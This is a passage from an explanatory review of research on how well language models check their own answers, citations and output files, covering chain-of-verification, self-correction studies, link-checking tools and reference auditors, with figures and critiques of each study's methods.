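The studies used different baselines. Calderon et al. and Gekhman et al. compared thinking with no thinking, while Davidson et al. compared medium effort with low effort, at which the models already think a little. Both results can be true if most of the benefit comes from the first bit of thinking. The filler experiment fits this, since extra length stopped helping after a point.

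The facts also differed. Questions in WikiProfile and EntityQuestions are mostly about people, works and organisations, which have many related facts that can lead a model to the answer. For example, recalling nine kings of Nepal helps it name the tenth. Recalling other games does little to help a model work out a particular game's score. Many of the numbers, particularly the lottery draws, may not be in the weights, and thinking recovers few facts that a model hasn't encoded.

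WikiProfile's scoring also makes the benefit look larger. A fact counts as known only if the model answers each of the four questions correctly more than half the time. If thinking raises the model's success rate on each question from 45% to 55%, the fact changes from unknown to known. Accuracy on single answers rose by only 7 and 11 percentage points in the tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Testing both kinds of fact with thinking off, at low effort, and at medium effort would show how much each of these differences matters.

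For the officer, turning thinking on may recover a date that the model has stored, but raising the effort of a model that already thinks may add little. Higher effort can even make the model worse at checking. GPT 5.4 Mini accepted more of the true statements at medium effort than at low effort, but it also accepted 57% of the false ones, up from 46%.

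## Experiments on models checking their own work unaided

Experiments on models checking their own work unaided began to appear in 2023. Their results seem to conflict, but much of the difference comes from how many errors the drafts contained and whether the model could simply delete them.

### Asking about each claim separately

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gave Meta's Llama 65B a routine with four steps:

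1. Write a draft answer.
2. Read the draft and write questions that would test its facts.
3. Answer those questions.
4. Rewrite the draft in the light of the answers.

In one example, ChatGPT lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked during the routine where she was born, ChatGPT answers Chicago, and the final list leaves her out.

The researchers tried several versions of the third step. In the joint version, the model answers the questions with the draft still in view, so it can copy the draft's mistakes into its answers. In the factored version, each question gets its own prompt without the draft. In another version, the model also states whether each answer agrees with the draft before rewriting it.

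The table shows the results for short biographies. An automatic fact-checker that retrieves source text judged whether the facts were right. The counts are approximate because they come from multiplying the average number of facts by the share that were right.

| Version | Right facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 9.3 | 7.3 | 55.9% |
| Joint | 7.8 | 5.0 | 60.8% |
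| Factored | 7.5 | 4.2 | 63.7% |
| Factored, with comparison | 8.8 | 3.5 | 71.4% |

The best version removed about half of the incorrect facts and lost only about one correct fact for every two biographies. Hiding the draft raised the share of correct facts by three percentage points, and the explicit comparison raised it by nearly eight.

The routine had a larger drawback on 56 questions that asked for lists, such as politicians born in Boston. The best version raised the share of correct entries from 17% to 36% and cut wrong entries from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but it also cut correct entries from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues call this a relatively small reduction, although it is more than a third of the few correct names the model had found. On a harder set of lists, the factored version cut wrong entries from 4.05 to 1.52 and lost hardly any correct ones.

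On questions with several right answers, the share that the model gave rose from 38% to 46%. The check therefore also brought out some answers that the draft had missed, so deletion doesn't explain all of the improvement.

Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions on the harder lists, with 22% of entries right compared with 19%. In the paper's examples, ChatGPT tends to agree with a claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it is true. The officer would therefore do better to ask "When did the town bring in its limit?" than "Did the town bring in its limit in 2009?"

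Llama 65B answered about 70% of the check questions correctly, while 17% of the entries in its lists were right. Writing a list requires recalling people born in a given city, while answering a check question requires recalling a given person's birthplace, which biographies normally state. A check can therefore replace a hard recall question with an easier one, so the 53-point difference doesn't measure how much the model knew but left out of its lists.

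### Asking who wrote an invented paper

The same idea can expose some fabricated citations. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had six models each supply 1,000 titles on computer science topics, then searched the web for each exact title to see whether it existed. GPT-4 had the lowest rate of invented titles, 46.8%.

The researchers then asked each model about the titles it had generated. The direct question was whether the paper exists, and the score was the share of "yes" replies in ten attempts. The indirect question was who wrote it. The model answered in three separate sessions and then judged how far the lists of authors overlapped. The lists should match if the model has learned who wrote the paper and vary if it is making up names. The method imitates detectives who interview witnesses separately.

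GPT-4's scores ranked a real title above an invented one about 88% of the time with the author question and 89% with the best direct question, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining the two did better still. The author question worked better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, but no method worked well for GPT-3 or the smaller Llama 2 models.

Consistent answers can also be wrong. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and all three times it said the authors were Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The invented title suggests those names so strongly that the answers agree. Most of the fabrications that İlter confirmed also recombine parts of real publications, so this check might well miss many of them. It also wrongly flags real papers whose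 authors the model has not stored.

The officer could use this method by opening three new chats for each reference, but looking up the title would be quicker. Agrawal and colleagues say a publication index would also detect fabrications more accurately. Their result is more useful as evidence about the cause, because it means GPT-4 often had information that could have stopped it from citing an invented paper.

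### False claims that defend an earlier answer

A model may sometimes write something it can recognise as false because it has already committed to an answer. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out. More than 95% of the time, each model began with yes or no and then wrote a justification. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and explained that it equals 13 × 745. When asked separately, it answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

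In a new session, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own incorrect justifications as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models judged only false claims, so a model that rejected every claim would have scored 100%. The test therefore does not measure how often a check would flag correct claims by mistake.

Zhang and colleagues also designed their questions to provoke this failure, and GPT-4 answered only 16.6% of them correctly. One of the three sets tested stored facts, with questions about whether a US state had ever had a senator who attended a certain university. GPT-4 named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who had studied at the University of Pennsylvania, but said in a new session that Hale had gone to Bowdoin. When told to think step by step, the models made no errors on this set. Changing the first request removed the errors without a later check, so models that think before answering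 should be less prone to them.

Errors also cluster in longer texts. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) examined long factual answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. An unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one, by a factor that rose with model size from 1.28 to 2.85. The factor rose from 1.08 to 1.71 among answers that contained both kinds of claim, a restriction that excludes topics the model knew nothing about.

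This pattern is consistent with one false statement leading to the next, but doesn't prove that this happens. A model may be accurate on one part of a topic and inaccurate on another, and its errors would then cluster without causing each other. The ratio can also rise simply because larger models make fewer errors after a correct claim.

### Reviews that lowered the score

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023, a different group from the Huang and colleagues who studied sharpening) tested whether models could improve their answers without any hint about which were wrong. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds.

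| Model | Questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Arithmetic word problems | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Common-sense multiple choice | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Factual, without sources | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | Arithmetic word problems | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | Common-sense multiple choice | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
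| GPT-4 | Factual, without sources | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

No score improved. Reitich later reanalysed the arithmetic result that GPT-4 got after one review. The factual questions are closest to the officer's task, but there were only 100 of them, so the drop of six in GPT-4's correct answers could be due to chance.

Earlier studies had reported gains on the same tests. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to an answer key, which was used to stop the review as soon as the model's answer was right, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. With the key, GPT-4's score rose from 49% to 59% on the factual questions, and GPT-3.5's rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the multiple-choice questions.

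The multiple-choice gain required almost no judgement. Those questions have five options. A program that picked blindly among the remaining options each time the key marked its answer wrong would fix half of the errors in two rounds, and would reach

$$75.8\% + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 24.2\% = 87.9\%.$$

Other gains came from a weak first request. An earlier study had reported that scores rose from 44% to 67% after review on a test that required text containing a given set of words. When Huang and colleagues stated the full requirements in the first request, the model scored 81.8% before review and 75.1% after. A fair test of checking therefore needs a first request that includes everything the model will later be told to check.

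A fair test of self-checking also needs to compare methods that use similar amounts of computation. Several copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers scored 83.0% on the arithmetic problems after producing nine responses. Taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

The wording of the review request affected accuracy, but neither wording was better in every test. GPT-4 Turbo's arithmetic score fell from 91.5% to 88.0% when it was asked to report any serious problems, but only to 91.0% when it was asked to verify the answer and explain. The milder request to verify also lowered Llama 2's arithmetic score less. On common-sense questions, however, Llama 2 fell from 64.0% to 24.0% when asked to verify and to 37.5% when asked to report problems. The wrong options in these questions often look relevant, so almost any request to reconsider may lead a weak model to switch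 answers.

Kamoi and colleagues surveyed earlier work in a 2024 paper, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* According to *Cross-Context Review*, the survey found no study that had shown successful self-correction with feedback from a prompted model, except on tasks exceptionally suited to self-correction.

Writing the lists in Chain-of-Verification may be such a task. In the drafts, 83% of the entries were wrong, and the model could check each entry with a simple question and drop any that failed. Only 4.5% of GPT-4's arithmetic answers were wrong, and it had to answer every question. As the arithmetic of a check predicts, reviewing a set like this can correct only a few answers but can make many right ones wrong.

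### The same error in two places

A model that doesn't fix an error may lack the necessary knowledge, or may have it and not use it. To separate these explanations, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same error either in the user's message or at the end of the model's own answer, which the model may then continue. In the simplest example, a model corrects a user who states that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the same statement is in its own answer, it stops without correcting it.

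Let $a_{\text{user}}$ be the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer when the error is in the user's message, and $a_{\text{own}}$ the share when it is in the model's own text. Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

$$1 - \frac{a_{\text{own}}}{a_{\text{user}}}.$$

The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. The next table shows how often these models reached the right answer in each condition, and what happened when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own text.

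| Test | Error in user's message | Error in own answer | Own answer, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| Word problems with planted errors | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder mathematics with errors from real model output | 62% | 20% | 50% |

A blind spot of 64.5% means that models correct an error 64.5% less often when it is in their own text than when it is in the user's message, not that they miss 64.5% of their errors. On the harder mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer in 2% of cases with the error in its own text and 18% with the error in the user's message. Its blind spot was therefore 89%, but it failed 82% of the time even with the error in the user's message.

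The two conditions also differ in that a user's message calls for a reply, while the model's own answer may already be complete. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate this effect from that of authorship. Neither condition includes a request to check. When the officer types "please check that", the model has to write something new, which might remove part of the blind spot.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training. More than half of the examples used to train ordinary chat models contain no words such as "wait" or "however", which often introduce a correction. In two sets of examples written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these sets reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

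Adding "Wait" also raised DeepSeek-V3's average from 57% to 90%, close to the 91% of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, likewise found that open models often fix errors planted in their own reasoning, even without training for long reasoning. Models therefore seem able to correct mathematical errors before that training, which mainly makes them use the ability.

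Planted errors in arithmetic are a poor guide to how well a small model repairs its own factual mistakes. Tsui also took factual errors that two small models had made and showed them to the same models as if they came from the user. Qwen2.5 7B reached the right answer in 5.3% of 76 cases, and Llama 3.1 8B in 10.8% of 130. These figures count only the errors that the models repaired, so they may have noticed more.

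### A new session with the same weights

A model may repeat its mistake even when it checks its answer in a new session. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested this with six small open models that accept images. Each model answered questions about medical images, such as what a scan shows or which side a finding is on, and then judged its own answers in a new session with the image in view. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

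That could just mean that they approve most answers, so the researchers had all six models judge wrong answers from every model, without showing which model had written each one. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how hard each error was to spot, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A model that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept 70% to 90% of comparable errors of its own.

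The model more likely misreads the image the same way twice than favors its own work, because it had no label to go by. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their wrong answers, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time. Hiding the draft, as Chain-of-Verification does, prevents copying but doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake again.

Jin and colleagues got better results from a narrower check. The model first answers again without seeing its original answer. If the two answers disagree, it writes one neutral question about the image detail that would settle which is right. A fresh session answers this question without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule uses the result to keep or withdraw the original approval. The check withdrew 23.9% of the wrong approvals and 12.1% of the right ones, so it did discriminate between right and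 wrong answers, but it still missed about three quarters of the errors.

Repeating an ordinary check hardly helped. After five rounds of using their own verdicts as feedback, the models had corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset. In 67% to 96% of those cases, they ended up approving a wrong answer.

Models accepted wrong answers about medical images 22 to 34 percentage points more often than wrong answers about general images, so 71% is not an estimate for factual text. But the underlying problem probably carries over to false dates that a model has stored.

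*Cross-Context Review* tested fresh sessions on text and code. Its corrected version supports a much weaker conclusion than the original. The author planted 150 errors in 30 Korean-language programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then had the same model review them in four ways.

| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
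| Fresh session, text only | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |

On a score that combines both columns, the fresh session with only the text did clearly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but it wasn't shown to be better than a single ordinary review (p = 0.26). The fresh session found 48% of the factual errors, and the single ordinary review found 50%.

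The original version had reported a clear advantage over the ordinary review too. The correction excludes one of that review's three runs because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the result files, so nobody can confirm that the model wrote them. The fresh sessions also reviewed in English and the others in Korean, which may have affected both the reviews and the program that matched findings to errors. The study is small, with one model and planted errors, and leaves the value of a fresh session unsettled.

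The author also had fresh sessions review the paper itself. One found 15 errors, including inconsistent numbers, but didn't question the references. A later session that focused on references found invented or incorrect author names in seven of the 15 entries. The author doesn't say whether this session could look anything up, so it may not have been an unaided check. Still, it would help for the officer to ask explicitly for a check of the references, because a general review may miss errors in them.

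### Training a model to judge its answers

Developers could also train models to check better. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They rewarded one copy of each model for solving the problems and another only for judging correctly whether its own solutions were right. The second copy judged equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

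The researchers then had all the copies judge solutions written by another model.

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The two smaller models learned to judge only when trained to do so. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't improve judging to the same extent. But the largest model's judging improved almost as much when it was trained to solve problems as when it was trained to judge, so this conclusion may not hold for larger models.

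Learning to judge also helped the models solve problems. Across six mathematics tests, the copies trained to judge scored about as well as those trained to solve. The largest model averaged 38.4% when trained to judge and 38.9% when trained to solve. The copies trained to judge also used far fewer tokens, about a quarter as many for the largest model.

All this evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check each final answer against a key and the model can find an error by redoing the work. Similar training on factual questions might teach a model to notice when it is guessing.

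### When unaided checks helped, did nothing or did harm

Unaided checks helped most when the draft had many errors, the model could delete doubtful claims, and it answered a separate, open question about each claim without seeing the draft. They also exposed false claims that a model had made to defend a hasty answer. In both cases, the model often had the right information but left it out because of how it wrote the draft.

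Checking helped little when the model made the same mistake on every attempt, as the medical models usually did. More rounds of checking didn't change this, and a second review in the same session found no more errors than the first.

Having models review their own answers made results worse when most of the answers were already right and the model had to answer again instead of abstaining. The harm was greatest for weaker models choosing among plausible options.

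Most of these experiments used models that are old or small by the standards of late 2026, and the harm may be less common in models trained to reason. Kalai and colleagues tested a model closer to current systems, having GPT-5 compare two of its own answers. This cut wrong answers by about two thirds because GPT-5 withheld doubtful answers rather than correcting them.

The officer could open a new session, ask an open question about each date and reference, and remove or mark any for which the answer doesn't match the page.

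## Experiments on checking against sources and files

Checking against sources can fix errors that an unaided check can't, such as a wrong year the model has learned, but how many it fixes depends on what the checker looks for. Confirming that a link opens is much easier than confirming that the page supports the sentence citing it.

### Links that lead nowhere

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten commercial systems gave in their answers to 100 research questions. The answers came from DRBench, a public benchmark in Chinese and English. Eight of the systems were chat models with web search, and the other two were *deep research agents*, which search and read in many steps before writing a long report.

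A program requested each address. A link counted as *non-resolving* if the connection failed or the server returned any error except 403, which many academic publishers send to automated visitors. The program then looked up every non-resolving address in the Wayback Machine. If the archive had a copy from any date, the link was *stale*, meaning the page had once existed. If it had none, the link was *hallucinated*.

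| System | Links | Non-resolving | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| Two Gemini 2.5 models with search | 4,042 | 5.4–5.9% | 4.6–4.8% | 0.8–1.1% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Four OpenAI models with search | 1,421 | 5.4–8.8% | 5.4–8.8% | 0% |
| Two Claude models with search | 2,376 | 7.8–8.5% | 3.0–3.2% | 4.8–5.2% |

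These systems are old by the standards of late 2026. The Claude models, for example, are 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Together, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with search. But Google's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links and about nine tenths of the invented ones. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than any of the four OpenAI models with search. The pooled rate therefore reflects Google's agent more than deep research in general. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, while Google's may combine the addresses of several pages into one that doesn't exist. They couldn't inspect either system to check this.

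The number of links in a report matters to a reader, as well as the share that are invented. Google's agent gave 113 links per report, of which about 15 would be invented. OpenAI's agent gave 41, of which one or two would be invented.

The Wayback Machine has no copy of many real pages, and if one of those pages disappears, the method counts its address as hallucinated. This makes the hallucination rate too high and the stale rate too low. Rao and colleagues acknowledge the problem but still call their hallucination rates conservative lower bounds, partly because they didn't count links to sites that blocked their program. That argument is weak because when they opened a sample of the blocked links in a full browser, 99.7% turned out not to be dead, so leaving them out can't have hidden many hallucinated links. A hallucinated address can also be counted as stale if the archive once saved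 an error page there, but this is probably rarer.

Together, the four OpenAI models with search gave roughly 110 failed links, and the archive had no copy of any of them. Rao and colleagues read this as a sign that the models wrote addresses without basing them on search results. But a flaw in the lookup could produce the same pattern. For example, if a product adds a tracking code to its links, the archive may have the page only under the address without that code.

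They also collected 168,021 links that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned when answering expert questions in 32 fields. The share that didn't resolve ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and it reached 17.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in medicine. The links came from the data fields in which each provider lists its search results, not from the text of the answers, so these shares are not quite error rates for citations. A dead link in those search results is probably due to an outdated search index more often than to a model making up the link.

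### Giving a model a link checker

Rao and colleagues turned their method into a free 83-line tool called urlhealth. It requests an address and returns one of four labels. *Live* means the page opened. *Dead* means the server returned a 404 error (page not found) but the archive has a copy, and *likely hallucinated* means the same error with no archived copy. *Unknown* covers everything else, including paywalls, blocked requests and timeouts.

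Three models each answered 435 of the expert questions with the tool and web search. They could check their links, replace the bad ones and check again. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this while writing the answer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did it in a separate turn afterwards. The table compares the results with the same models' links on the same questions without the tool. Its third column adds up the dead and likely hallucinated links among all the links the models proposed, including any they later dropped.

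| Model | Non-resolving, without the tool | Non-resolving, all links proposed with the tool | Non-resolving, final answers with the tool | Unknown, all links proposed with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The percentages fall from the first column to the third by a factor of 26 for GPT-5.1, 79 for Gemini and about 6 for Claude. This is by far the largest improvement from checking in any of the experiments covered so far.

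However, most of the improvement seems to have come before the models corrected anything. Only 2.4% of the links that GPT-5.1 proposed were bad, compared with the roughly 16% expected if the tool had worked only by catching bad links. Correction accounts for just 1.8 percentage points of the total fall of more than 15 in the rate of bad links. Claude's rate is slightly higher in its final answers than among all its proposed links, so the two columns may not use the same base.

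Something else must therefore have changed between the two conditions. One difference is that GPT-5.1 averaged 46 links per question in the main study and 11 with the tool. If the links without the tool again came from the providers' lists of search results, they include many pages that the model didn't select as citations, so the two sets of links aren't comparable. Having a checker available may also make a model more selective, which would be a real benefit, but the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

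The rates without the tool are also puzzling. In the main study, 8.5% of GPT-5.1's links and 9.4% of Claude's failed to resolve. The experiment used a subset of the same questions and a tool that counts fewer kinds of failure, so both rates should have been somewhat lower. Claude's rate fell to 4.9%, but GPT-5.1's rose to 16.0%.

Another weakness is that Rao and colleagues never asked the models to check their links without urlhealth. A model with web search could reopen each page itself, so some of the gain may come from the request to check rather than the tool. Testing this would take a third group of answers, with the same instruction and search but no urlhealth.

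Some of the unknown links are also failures. In a browser audit of 600 unknown links from the runs without the tool, 11% were dead. If the same share applies to the runs with the tool, about 2% of GPT-5.1's links were dead but undetected, several times the reported final rate of 0.6%. Gemini's 79-fold improvement is especially uncertain because its final rate amounts to about three links in 4,000.

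A larger problem is that even a perfect link check approves any page that opens, so a model can pass it by replacing an invented address with the home page of a transport ministry. The officer would then have a working link to a page with nothing about pedestrian injuries.

### Real papers with the wrong details

A link check can miss many problems with medical references. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a medRxiv preprint, not yet peer reviewed, by Shin, Lee and colleagues. They had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 cardiology reviews with web search on, then compared all 8,050 references with PubMed, the main index of medical research. The share of references with problems was 11.5% for GPT-5.5, 29.2% for Claude and 29.6% for Gemini. At about 30 references per review, that is three or four bad references in a typical GPT-5.5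 review and nearly nine in a typical Claude or Gemini review.

Only 0.6% of the errors were pure fabrications. In 77% of them, the reference had a valid PubMed identifier that belonged to a different article. A link built from such an identifier opens normally, so urlhealth would label it live.

The researchers counted errors in bibliographic details, where the identifier does not match the rest of the reference. A program can find these by comparing the reference with the record. Yesil Science describes them as real papers cited for claims they do not contain, which would make them unsupported citations, but the paper the model meant to cite may well support the claim.

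Shin and colleagues also tested a check based on Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes questions about its draft and answers them separately. On 270 references that experts had judged, the check flagged 60 of the 62 bad ones and wrongly flagged three of the 208 good ones, a specificity of 98.6%. With only 62 bad references, the true detection rate could be as low as about 89%, and the test covered a single specialty. Even so, the check did far better than the original routine did on lists and biographies, where the model relied only on its memory. Yesil Science doesn't state what the new version consulted, but it probably looked up the identifiers, since it could hardly have matched thousands of possible ones to articles from memory.

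In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks references from any field. One model extracts the title, authors, venue, year and identifier of each reference in a paper's list. The system then looks for the reference among those it has already verified, then on the web, and finally on Google Scholar and publishers' pages, stopping when it finds a match. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model, compares the reference with the search results and is instructed not to use its own knowledge. The title must match word for word, but the rules allow for initials, abbreviated journal names, and a difference of up to two years between a preprint and the published version.

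The researchers tested CiteAudit on two sets of references. The first mixes 3,586 intact references with 2,500 that they altered, for example by swapping a technical term in the title or adding an author. The second contains 2,889 correct and 467 faulty references from real manuscripts. Faulty references include real papers cited with wrong details as well as invented papers. The table shows how often CiteAudit and four other checkers flagged each kind.

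| Checker | Altered, flagged | Intact, flagged | Real-world faulty, flagged | Real-world correct, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |

CiteAudit correctly classified 96.6% of the references in the first set and 94.9% in the second. Rao and colleagues give its accuracy as 97% and 90%, apparently from an earlier version of the paper. For comparison, a program that approved every reference in the second set would score 86%.

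GPT-5.2 never flagged a correct reference in the first set but flagged nearly half of them in the second. Shi and colleagues argue that their altered references are realistic because GPTZero caught the same share of faulty references in both sets. That comparison leaves out the correct references, which GPTZero wrongly flagged 17% of the time in one set and 47% in the other. References in real manuscripts are often incomplete or oddly formatted, so a tidy test set doesn't show how often a checker will wrongly flag them.

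CiteAudit's own false alarms would be a burden in ordinary use. In the real-world set, where 14% of the references were faulty, three quarters of its flags were right. If only 1% of references were faulty, the same error rates would make about one flag in six right:

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.951}{0.01 \times 0.951 + 0.99 \times 0.052} \approx 16\%.$$

Someone would have to check the rest by hand, which is easy for the officer's page of five references but a lot of work for a publisher that screens thousands of papers.

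The comparison still shows how much the lookup matters. CiteAudit uses a cheaper model than Gemini 3 Pro to judge references, yet it caught more faulty references and flagged fewer correct ones in both sets.

### Whether the source supports the claim

CiteAudit would approve the officer's unsupported citation of the study of residential streets in one city, because it never compares a paper's findings with the sentence that cites the paper.

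RARR, an earlier system by Luyu Gao and colleagues, searched the web for evidence about the claims in a finished text and rewrote the parts that the evidence didn't support. CRITIC, a method from 2023, had a model use tools such as a search engine to criticise its own answer and then revise it. Both checked the draft against information they had looked up instead of relying on the model's opinion of it. Rao and colleagues point out that RARR works on claims, not references, and assumes that evidence for a claim exists somewhere on the web. It has no step for checking whether a web address in the draft ever existed.

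Later systems start from the citation, and Rao and colleagues review several. SemanticCite reads the full text of a source and classifies citations as supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain, with a weighted accuracy of 84%. MisCiteBench, a set of 6,350 expert-validated miscitations in 254 fields, reports near-perfect accuracy when the checker could open the cited paper, and 66% to 80% when the paper was behind a paywall. An abstract often doesn't contain the detail needed to judge a citation, such as which streets a study covered.

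Work on research reports suggests that cited sources more often fail to support a claim than fail to exist. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang found in 2023 that the citations of four AI search engines fully supported only 51.5% of their sentences. In DRBench, from 2025, the pages that systems cited supported 78% to 94% of the linked claims. Grading is stricter in DRACO, a 2026 benchmark of 100 tasks drawn from real use of the search company Perplexity. The best research agent scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy, the two weakest parts of its reports. The three tests used different tasks and standards, so their figures don't show a trend.

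Rao and colleagues note that DRBench's measure of support assumes that the pages can be opened. Combining its figures with theirs gives a rough idea of how many citations a reader could use. If a share $n$ of links doesn't resolve, and a share $a$ of the rest supports the claim, then

$$\text{usable} = (1 - n)\,a.$$

For OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1% of links were dead ($n$) and 78% of the citations with live links supported the claim ($a$), so about 70% of all its citations were usable. Replacing every dead link with a live one of the same average quality would raise this only to 78%, because the other 22% would lead to pages that don't support the claim. Some of the links probably died between the two studies, which makes the benefit of link checking look larger than it was when the agent wrote its reports.

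Repairing a citation can produce an unsupported one, because after a link fails, the model usually keeps its sentence and looks for a page that fits. Jonas Wallat and colleagues found a similar problem in up to 57% of citations in answers based on retrieved documents. The model had written the claim from memory and then attached a document that matched on the surface. It is safer to start from the source and rewrite the sentence to match it, even if this makes the claim narrower. The officer's sentence would then be about residential streets in one city.

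A supported claim can still be false, because the source may be wrong. For example, checking a claim about a town's speed limit against an outdated page would confirm the old limit. Checking whether a source is reliable takes another source or a person who knows the field.

### Looking at the finished file

Some errors are visible only in the file the reader opens. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected work tasks, such as preparing a slide deck or a spreadsheet, from professionals in 44 occupations. Other professionals then compared a model's version with a human expert's, without being told which was which.

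GPT-5 lost these comparisons mainly because of formatting errors. More than half of its PDF files had black squares in place of characters, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had what the researchers call egregious formatting errors. The model could convert a file into images and look at them, but did so only 15% of the time.

OpenAI researchers wrote a general prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work before submitting it. The model had to convert every page or slide to an image, look for text that was cut off or overlapping, run a program to find blank pages, match each part of the request to a part of the file, and open every file to make sure it worked. If it found a problem, it had to fix it and start again. With this prompt, GPT-5 inspected its files visually 97% of the time. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%, and experts preferred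 its work over the human version 5 percentage points more often.

This is one of the clearest cases of a model that could check its work but didn't by default. The rise from 15% to 97% took only an instruction. The effect of the checking itself is less clear because the prompt also gave a good deal of formatting advice, including which program to use for PDFs, which fonts to choose and how long the closing message should be. It also banned a special kind of hyphen that displays badly on some computers, which may have removed many of the black squares without any inspection. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the increase in inspection, but they don't report testing the advice without the checks.

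The experiment also doesn't show that checking made the content more accurate. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the prompt as encouraging the model to check for correctness, but none of its five mandatory steps requires comparing a fact with a source or recalculating a figure. The experts judged the whole product, so a better layout could have swayed their judgment even if every number stayed the same. In the officer's case, such a prompt would catch a reference list that runs off the page, but not the wrong year.

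### Acting on the result

After GPT-5 had looked at nearly all its files, almost two thirds of its PowerPoint presentations still had egregious errors. The model either didn't notice them in the images or couldn't fix them. Rao and colleagues saw a more extreme failure in a preliminary test of gpt-5-nano, a small model. It called urlhealth, was told that an address was probably invented, and then proposed the same address again. 48 invented addresses survived through as many as 14 rounds of correction, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers weren't live. In the earlier notation, the tool made $d$, the share of errors found, very high, but $s$, the share of those the model repaired, was low.

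When a check returns a simple label, the scaffold can act on it without leaving the decision to the model. If a link is labelled likely hallucinated, the scaffold can block the answer, or delete the link and mark the sentence as unsourced. This is harder to automate when a paper supports only half of a sentence, because someone has to rewrite the sentence.

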